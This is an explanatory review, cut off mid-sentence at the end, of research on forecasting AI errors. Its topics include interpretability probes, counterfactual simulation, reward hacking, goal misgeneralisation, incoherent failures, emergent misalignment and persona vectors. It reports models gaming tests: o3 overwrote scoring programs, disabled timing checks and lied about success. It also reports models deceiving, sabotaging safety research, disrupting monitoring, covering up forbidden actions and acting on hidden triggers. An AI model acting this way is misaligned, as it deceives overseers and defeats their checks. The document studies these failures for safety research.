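Researchers trained 270 very small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. A network could accept every string with as many opening brackets as closing ones, or only those whose brackets were also properly nested, so that each closing bracket matched an earlier opening one.

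| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
|)) | No | No | Yes |
| ))(( | Yes | No | No |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, weight decay and random starting points. All classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings of the third kind, for which the rules give different answers. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Many others fell in between. Eighteen networks accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones.

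A developer testing only familiar strings would have seen no difference between these networks. To predict how they would differ on new strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads connected with nesting. In a properly nested string, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point. Some heads separated positions that violated this condition from those that didn't by giving one group more attention. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, and predicted that networks with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

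None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 larger networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. However, the forecast missed 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

The researchers applied the same idea to 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the grammar should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that has only learned to move the first auxiliary verb would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences. Having a head that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule, with a precision of 76% and a recall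 of 85%. Since 59 of the 79 models had such a head, these figures imply that about two-thirds of all the models followed the grammatical rule, so the precision is only modestly better than the base rate.

For the bracket networks, Li and colleagues also compared the forecast with two others. One used only the network's depth, width and weight decay, not its internal workings. The other used five measures of attention that are not specific to nesting, such as the largest attention weight.

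| Predictor | AUROC, familiar training settings | AUROC, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention measures | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The settings alone gave the best forecast when the predictor had been trained on networks with the same settings. For networks with unfamiliar settings, that forecast was little better than guessing, but the internal measures were still useful. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' ratings of task demands had their main advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks.

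The general attention measures did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns. This is good evidence that a network's internals can predict its behaviour, but weaker evidence that researchers need to understand those internals to make the predictions. The advantage of the hierarchical heads is that a person can see why they might predict nesting.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

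Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly over the string. If the heads carried out the rule, the networks should have followed it less closely afterwards.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the nesting condition. Flattening the attention made networks with these heads follow the nesting rule less closely. It made networks with sign-matching heads, whose preference depends on the last bracket in the string, follow the rule more closely. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a network had learned the rule, even though the heads interfered with it.

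Li and colleagues conclude that an internal pattern can be useful for predicting a behaviour even if it does not cause it. They compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers without supposing that the hair causes the response. Philosophers would call this view instrumentalist because it judges a theory by its predictions, not by whether the things it describes are real.

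The opposite effect in the bracket experiment depends on how the researchers classified the heads, which makes the result less decisive. They found the effect when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types, so the heads that supplied the forecast mostly seemed to support the rule.

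The English models are a clearer example of heads that had some predictive value but made no measurable contribution. Removing the heads that predicted the grammatical rule changed the models' use of it by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues describe the conflict between prediction and causation in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

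A forecast can be accurate without a true causal account, just as a falling barometer can warn of a storm without causing it. But a forecaster who doesn't know why a pattern predicts an error also doesn't know when the pattern will stop predicting it. Li and colleagues could measure how well their pattern worked because they had hundreds of networks trained on the same task. A developer about to release a model usually has only that model and a few older ones, trained in different ways.

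Ablation doesn't fully solve this problem either. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar inputs might have dismissed attention patterns that mattered a lot under distribution shift.

### Checking whether a model computed its answer normally

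The evidence for causal accounts is stronger when the aim is to predict whether a particular answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed a method called counterfactual simulation and tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The method works as follows:

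1. **Write down an algorithm.** Here, the algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true.
2. **Find the intermediate results in the network.** The researchers search for a part of the activations that represents, for example, whether the price is above the lower bound. If they have found the right part, swapping it between two prompts should change the answer as the algorithm implies.
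3. **Run the model on a new prompt.** They record its answer and copy the activations from that part of the network.
4. **Paste the copied activations into other runs.** These runs use prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
5. **Calculate the score.** This is the share of the altered runs that give the answer the algorithm implies.

If there are k altered runs,

score = (runs with the expected answer) / k

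For example, if 18 of 20 runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. An intermediate result should work in any prompt if the model computed it in the usual way. If an unfamiliar currency symbol disrupted the computation, the pasted activations are likely to give inconsistent answers.

Huang and colleagues changed each of five tasks in two ways that should not have affected the right answer but made the model less accurate.

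| Task | What the model does | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Checks a price against two bounds | Currency format; typing errors |
| Indirect object identification | Works out which of two named people is the recipient | Language; wording |
| RAVEL | Recalls facts | Language; examples in the prompt |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions | Symbols for the options; distracting text |
| UnlearnHP | Follows an instruction to ignore what it knows about Harry Potter | Length; wording |

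Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. In the price task, a probe trained on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency was changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856, so a developer who had compared them on familiar prompts would have chosen the method that did worse after the change. The probe had apparently learned to recognise signs of a right answer that held only for the original prompts.

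The advantage was smaller when researchers knew less about how the model does the task. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, which have little in common except the multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 compared with 0.785). On questions with distracting text, counterfactual simulation predicted it better (0.810 compared with 0.770).

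Some activations in the early layers strongly affected the model's answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not its final answer is right. A forecaster would need to identify which of the steps that affect the answer goes wrong.

These findings don't contradict those from the bracket networks, because Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each would follow, while Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model. The two studies suggest that a causal account makes a prediction more likely to hold under distribution shift but isn't always necessary.

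Counterfactual simulation scores an answer by running the model on the new prompt, so it cannot predict in advance which prompts will cause errors. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of altered runs. A developer could still use it before release by running it on many prompts without known answers and sending the low-scoring ones to human reviewers. This would only be possible for tasks with a known algorithm. Researchers can write one for comparing prices, but it is much harder to specify one for managing a company's servers.

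### A competition to identify brittle reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition linked to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which teams build systems to solve olympiad problems. The proposed competition is a more demanding test because it uses strong models and difficult problems.

Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. For example, the organisers might change a triangle's side lengths in a geometry problem. They write a short program for each problem that calculates the right answer for any permitted numbers, so they can generate and mark as many versions as they like. They report that such changes can mislead even GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

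The plan was to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The organisers leave out cases with unclear outcomes, which makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the task easier than in practice.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two starting methods on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. A probe that read the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, with a margin of 7.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time, with a margin of 10 points. Neither method uses an explanation of how the model solves the problem.

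Submissions to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* closed on 25 October 2026, and the workshop is on 11 December, according to the competition's website. No final results appear to have been published by early December.

A high winning score would not necessarily show that mechanistic explanation works, because the rules allow entries to use token probabilities and other statistics that require no understanding of the network. The results would be more informative if the organisers also reported how much worse the best entries score without access to the model's internals. A developer who can generate and mark changed versions of a problem can run the model on them instead of forecasting its errors, so forecasts from internals would be most valuable for tasks where nobody can do that.

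### Explanations that change with the wording

Many claims about what happens inside a large model come from studying a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce part of the model's activity. Researchers use the second network because the model's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the second network's features are easier to label. Forecasts based on these features can be wrong if the second network does not match the model.

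Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features activate after small changes in wording. In one example, a sentence about growing bacteria activates features for cultivating a pathogen. After a minor rewording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture instead, so a safety reviewer who relied on these features would let the request through.

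Researchers measured how many of the 20 strongest features stayed the same in adversarial tests on five families of open models. For a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, the results correspond to an average of about 11 of the 20 features staying the same after they replaced one word with a synonym, and about 5 after they paraphrased the sentence. The features for Gemma 2 2B were more stable, at about 18 and 14 respectively.

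Some of this change may reflect real changes in the model, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements in one of Ladner and Althoff's experiments. To separate these from errors in the stand-in, they used formal verification, which can prove a limit on the difference between the stand-in and the model for every input in a defined range. They found substantial differences throughout GPT-2, which tended to grow in the later layers. Retraining a sparse autoencoder reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but even then, only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to remain after rewording.

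These proofs cover one layer at a time, because current verification tools can't handle a whole language model. Even a complete proof would show only that the stand-in matched the model within the chosen range. The researchers would still have to label the features correctly and work out which errors those features lead to.

Gurnee and colleagues also used a stand-in to find the line-breaking mechanism, but they then tested their account by changing activations in Claude itself. This test makes their account much more trustworthy than a list of feature labels.

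### Agents whose errors have no single source

Agents are especially difficult to explain in this way, although they are among the systems most likely to make high-stakes errors. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions. In about a third of 2,071 actions, it tried to use something that was not on the list. It often tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

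A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model produced any tokens. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found corrected 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

These results would be less useful if errors were rare. Suppose an agent made 10 such errors in 1,000 actions. If the percentages stayed the same, applying the correction to every action would fix 8 or 9 errors but spoil about 69 valid actions. A developer would need a much more precise predictor to decide when to intervene.

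Aghzal and colleagues were far less successful at explaining the errors. Adjusting the heads and layers that seemed most responsible corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. The computation appeared to be spread across many parts of the network, and the relevant part of the prompt differed from case to case. In about half of the valid steps, for example, the model could still recover the right action from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list. A small change to the list's format also greatly weakened the correction, which suggests that the probe had found something specific to the original format.

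Standard experiments on mechanisms compare two prompts that differ in only one respect. For an agent, one different action changes the page, the history and the available choices, so the two runs soon have little in common. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the action the model had chosen, but this produced the error in only 38% of cases.

### From complete accounts to practical tools

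These difficulties have changed what the leading laboratories work on. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems more directly relevant to safety.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

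The change is also a response to new problems. Anthropic's models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to those causes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

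Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate a network's activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. These monitors, like the alarms for repetition loops, do not replace a forecast made before release.

The team still aims to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. Persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits, have the same purpose. Such predictions could be useful without a complete account of the network, provided someone checks them against models that have already been trained.

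## Forecasts of harmful goals and traits

A model can do harm without misunderstanding its task. For example, a coding agent that has learned to pass tests by any means may rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program, even if it can correctly state what the user wanted. To forecast such behaviour, researchers need a theory of what goals a model learns in training, as well as a theory of where its answers go wrong. A theory of goals matters for high-stakes errors because a capable system with a harmful goal could work towards it over many steps. Researchers cannot observe a goal directly, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour or, as with persona vectors, from its internal activity.

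### A 2016 forecast about flawed rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, expected this to lead to reward hacking, of which calculator hacking is a recent example. In their own example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess simply closes its eyes. They thought the problem was probably general and would become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex. They listed six causes:

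- The system sees only part of the world, so designers reward what it can see.
- A complicated system contains more bugs to exploit.
- Rewards for abstract ideas often need a learned judge, which a system can fool.
- A measure that normally accompanies success may stop doing so once a system maximises it. A robot that earns reward for using bleach might pour it down the drain.
- A reward can reinforce itself. An algorithm that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still.
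- Some sensor or program has to calculate the reward, and the system may tamper with it.

Part of this was fitted to existing evidence, because Amodei and colleagues already knew of systems that won video games by exploiting glitches. They forecast that the problem would persist and grow, but gave no rate or date. No single result could therefore have refuted the forecast, but if reward hacking had faded away over a decade, that would have been strong evidence against it.

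*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent evaluator. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and it disabled part of the timing check. In another task, it replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success. This closely resembles an example from 2016 in which a game-playing system tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

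METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from a set about AI research. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may explain some of the difference. o3 also often seemed to know that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether the graphics-chip plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

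Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task it planned to hack the reward in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer intended. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, found hacking in all 10 runs on a similar task. An instruction that described the situation more fully reduced this to 3.

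### What the 2016 forecast got right

Later studies support the claim that training on rewards is a cause. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the theory, since developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and code. Some of the increase probably reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get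 far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could complete honestly. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. A model with the same base but different post-training had a rate of 0.6%.

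Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the opportunities to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models (from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, for example), although the smallest increases could have been due to chance. In chains of tasks, the rate rose sharply when the chain reached five steps. The fifth step was also the first that the agent couldn't check for itself, so the chain's length may not be the only reason for the rise.

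These results support the expectation that reward hacking would grow with task complexity. The evidence on whether it grows with model capability is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews three comparisons. One found more hacking in more capable models except in the GPT family, another found the same except in Claude models, and a third found less hacking in more capable models. A developer who took the 2016 paper to forecast a steady rise from each model to the next would often have been wrong.

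The forecast was still useful because the causes it identified suggested remedies. Amodei and colleagues had proposed careful engineering and isolating the system from its reward signal. When Thaman protected the scoring files and checked each step more strictly, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Reward hacking also occurs outside researchers' own test software. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found it in tests of two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions in which nearly 2% contained flagrant or highly consequential cheating, such as lying about whether a task had succeeded.

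Some apparent cases are less convincing. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a set of small grid games that researchers designed in 2017 to separate the visible reward from a hidden safety score. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one rewarded square instead of completing laps. But this earned a visible reward of only 9.4, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.1. The prompt described neither the goal nor the reward, so GPT-5-mini may have just been playing badly. In another game, the Qwen model got a high safety score for not resisting an interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect.

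Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the reward rose but the safety score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models settled on a strategy that worked well enough before they found a safe one.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a flawless reward. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training and so earn the same reward. If the goals conflict in a later setting, the system may competently pursue the unintended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the system scores badly on the training reward in the new setting.

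Researchers discussed this possibility for several years before anyone demonstrated it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first demonstrations, including one in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

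The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its ability had carried over without the intended goal. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so "go right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

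Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. A tester who suspected that the coin's position mattered could therefore have exposed the fault and largely fixed it by varying that position.

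Two of the other demonstrations came from ideas researchers had posted on a forum in 2019 and 2020. In one, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chests. Barnett had proposed this test in a post called "A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment", so the expected direction of the result was public two years before the experiment.

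These forecasts were more specific than the one about reward hacking because they specified a coincidence in the training data, a change that would break it and roughly what the agent would do afterwards. But the theory doesn't predict which of several possible goals a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected systems to prefer goals that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback, which still leaves many possibilities. In one maze, they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, and they couldn't have predicted from the theory that it would choose colour over shape.

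The same difficulty is much greater for a language model, because pleasing the user, obeying the developer and satisfying the grader lead to similar behaviour in most training tasks. Rogero describes a 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that separated these goals. The researchers taught o3 that the user's wishes and the grader's preferences differed, then observed which it followed. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. METR's results fit this pattern. Its tests gave o3 no reward, so a likely explanation for the cheating is that o3 had learned to pursue high scores in training and continued to do so in tests that looked similar.

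### Coherent goals or a hot mess

The CoinRun agent failed coherently, meaning that it consistently did the same wrong thing and did it well. Many arguments about catastrophic risk rest on the assumption that far more capable systems would fail this way. On this view, a system with the wrong goal could seek power or resist shutdown, because either would help it achieve almost any goal.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a different view, the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. The failures of advanced AI would therefore resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a plan. The original evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group gave lower rankings to the entities that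 the first group considered more intelligent. This is weak evidence because it measures people's impressions.

The two views lead to different forecasts about repeated attempts at a task. If failures come from a stable goal, each attempt should produce the same harmful result, and taking a majority vote won't help. If failures are inconsistent, the attempts should go wrong in different ways, and a vote should remove many of the errors.

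Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it approaches 1 if the wrong answers have nothing in common.

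Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A, and a model answers A half the time and B half the time. In one simple version of the calculation, each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the right one is (1, 0, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The squared distance between each answer and the average is also 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 and the error-incoherence is 50%.

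| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 67% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The main results use a related formula based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities, but this simpler version gave a similar picture.

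### Results by difficulty and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and GPQA, which has harder science questions), real software bugs to fix, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. In most tests, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

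The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They split these answers at the median length and found more incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

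The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, using this as a measure of difficulty. On the easiest questions, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions bias shrank faster than variance as size increased.

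The same thing happened in an artificial task where small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to get there reliably.

Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number, so an average of four had about a quarter of the variance of a single answer. A developer can average answers to exam questions, but this doesn't work for agent actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

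Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. The finding about length is strong for the models they tested, but the one about size is much weaker because the language-model evidence comes mainly from one family of open models with at most 32 billion weights.

### Whether inconsistent errors rule out a harmful goal

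These results may not reveal much about goals. Most of the tasks were ordinary problems with known answers, and a model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually isn't pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues measured bias only against a right answer, so they could not calculate it for open-ended questions about shutdown and measured only how much the answers differed. Those answers could differ even if the goal stayed the same, just as a person determined to keep a job might give a different argument each time.

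A model that rarely errs, but always errs in the same way, can also get a high error-incoherence score. In the last row of the table, every error is the same, yet the score is 90%. If a model chose the same harmful action in one attempt out of a thousand, the score would be 99.9%. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a rare tendency toward one particular harmful action, which is the kind of failure that matters most for high-stakes errors. This effect doesn't account for the main findings, since incoherence fell on easy questions as models improved.

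Hägele and colleagues note a further limit of their own work. Bias can come from a model's failure to learn its training objective or from an objective that differs from what the designer wanted, and they believe their tasks had little of the second kind. They worry that the second kind would come to dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. They therefore see their results as a reason to work more on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

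Reward hacking suggests that this worry is justified. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds when developers blocked one way of cheating, and in one case models broke into outside systems, apparently to cheat on a test. These agents seem to have kept the same aim while changing methods many times. This doesn't look like random error, though it is far from a lasting plan to seize power. Models seem likely to fail both by making random errors and by persistently pursuing the wrong aim, and a forecaster who expected only one would probably miss the other.

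### Emergent misalignment

Researchers failed to foresee an important finding about harmful traits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples contained no other harmful content. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice.

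On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a wider set of preregistered questions. The lower figure is a better guide to how common the problem was, because the researchers chose the eight questions to display it.

Two comparison models gave almost no such answers. One was trained on secure code, and the other was trained on the same insecure code but with users who requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough to produce the effect. It also seemed to matter that the assistant was secretly harming someone who had asked for help.

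There is unusually good evidence that this result surprised researchers. Betley and colleagues found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Before publication, they also asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that these experts found the real result highly unexpected. The theories of 2016 and 2019 had led people to expect systems that exploit rewards or pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, but gave no reason to expect that training a model on bad code would make it praise tyranny.

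The leading explanation, which came later, is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training mostly selects one of them, a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant wouldn't secretly sabotage a user's code, so training on such examples may shift the model towards a character who would, and who also has unpleasant opinions. This explanation was fitted to the original result, but it can also produce forecasts, such as that training on other kinds of bad conduct should also lead to wider bad behaviour. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on harmless-looking reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

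Anthropic found something similar in a more realistic setting. According to Rogero, models that learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved.

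A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. As in the computer-security class example, the same act then no longer implies a dishonest character. Researchers still don't fully understand why this remedy works.

### Forecasting a trait from the training data

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues offered a way to forecast such changes before training a model. To find the persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), researchers follow these steps:

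1. Write a description of the trait, and use it to write prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Use another model to check the answers, and keep those that show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the network's activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

If the vector represents the trait, adding it to the network's activity should strengthen the trait, and this is what happens.

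To forecast the effect of a training set, Chen and colleagues compared its answers with those the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = average of (a_training − a_own) · v

Here a_training is the network's average activation on a training answer, a_own is its average activation on its own answer to the same prompt, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the training answers average 3 along the "evil" vector and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2, and the forecast is that training will make the model more evil. If the difference is 0, the forecast is no change.

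Chen and colleagues tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data designed to produce the traits and on data with flaws in narrow subjects, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. After training, they measured how far each model's activity had moved along each vector. This movement correlated with the strength of the trait at 0.76 to 0.97. The projection difference, which they could calculate before training, also predicted the trait well.

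These correlations are high, but Chen and colleagues also found correlations between 0.34 and 0.86 when they used the vector for one trait to predict a different trait. Data that makes a model worse in one way often makes it worse in others, so some of the apparent accuracy must come from this general change. The training sets also ranged from normal to badly flawed, which made them easier to rank than the similar sets a developer might choose between. In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues searched collections of real conversations for examples with a high projection difference. Models trained on these examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones.

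A developer can't tell from a correlation alone how often the finished model will behave badly. To turn a projection difference into a rate, the developer would have to train several models on different data and measure the results. A small amount of harmful data can also have little effect on the average difference. If 1% of the examples have a difference of 10 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.1, so a developer should look at individual examples too.

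The method's main advantage is that nobody has to foresee the connection between the data and the trait. A developer could check every new training set against a standard list of harmful traits. Such a check might have flagged the insecure code, even though the experts would not have expected a problem. That is a guess, because the connection was already known when Chen and colleagues chose their training sets. The check would still miss any trait that isn't on the list.

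Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when these directions appear. They extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The earliest usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

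Vectors from early in pre-training also changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained assistant, even though the earliest vectors pointed in a different direction from the final ones (their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction). The results were similar for a second open model, Apertus. This supports the idea that post-training selects from characters the model has already learned. It also suggests that a developer could find the vectors in a base model and use them to screen the data for every later stage. However, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the vectors could change a model's behaviour, not whether they could forecast the effects of new data.

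Harmful traits that appear only in certain circumstances are harder to forecast. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and it gave hostile answers only when that phrase was present. Rogero also cites a 2026 study, *Conditional Misalignment* by Dubiński and colleagues, in which common remedies for emergent misalignment suppressed it except when such triggers were present. A developer who checked the forecast by asking the finished model the usual questions, without the trigger, could wrongly conclude that the forecast was false.

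## From a predicted error to a predicted harm

A developer who correctly forecasts an error, or even a harmful trait, still can't say how much damage to expect. An error does harm only if it happens where it matters and nobody catches it in time. Theories of training, psychology and internal mechanisms mostly concern the error itself.

### A rare error that does more damage

For one kind of error, the expected harm over some period is

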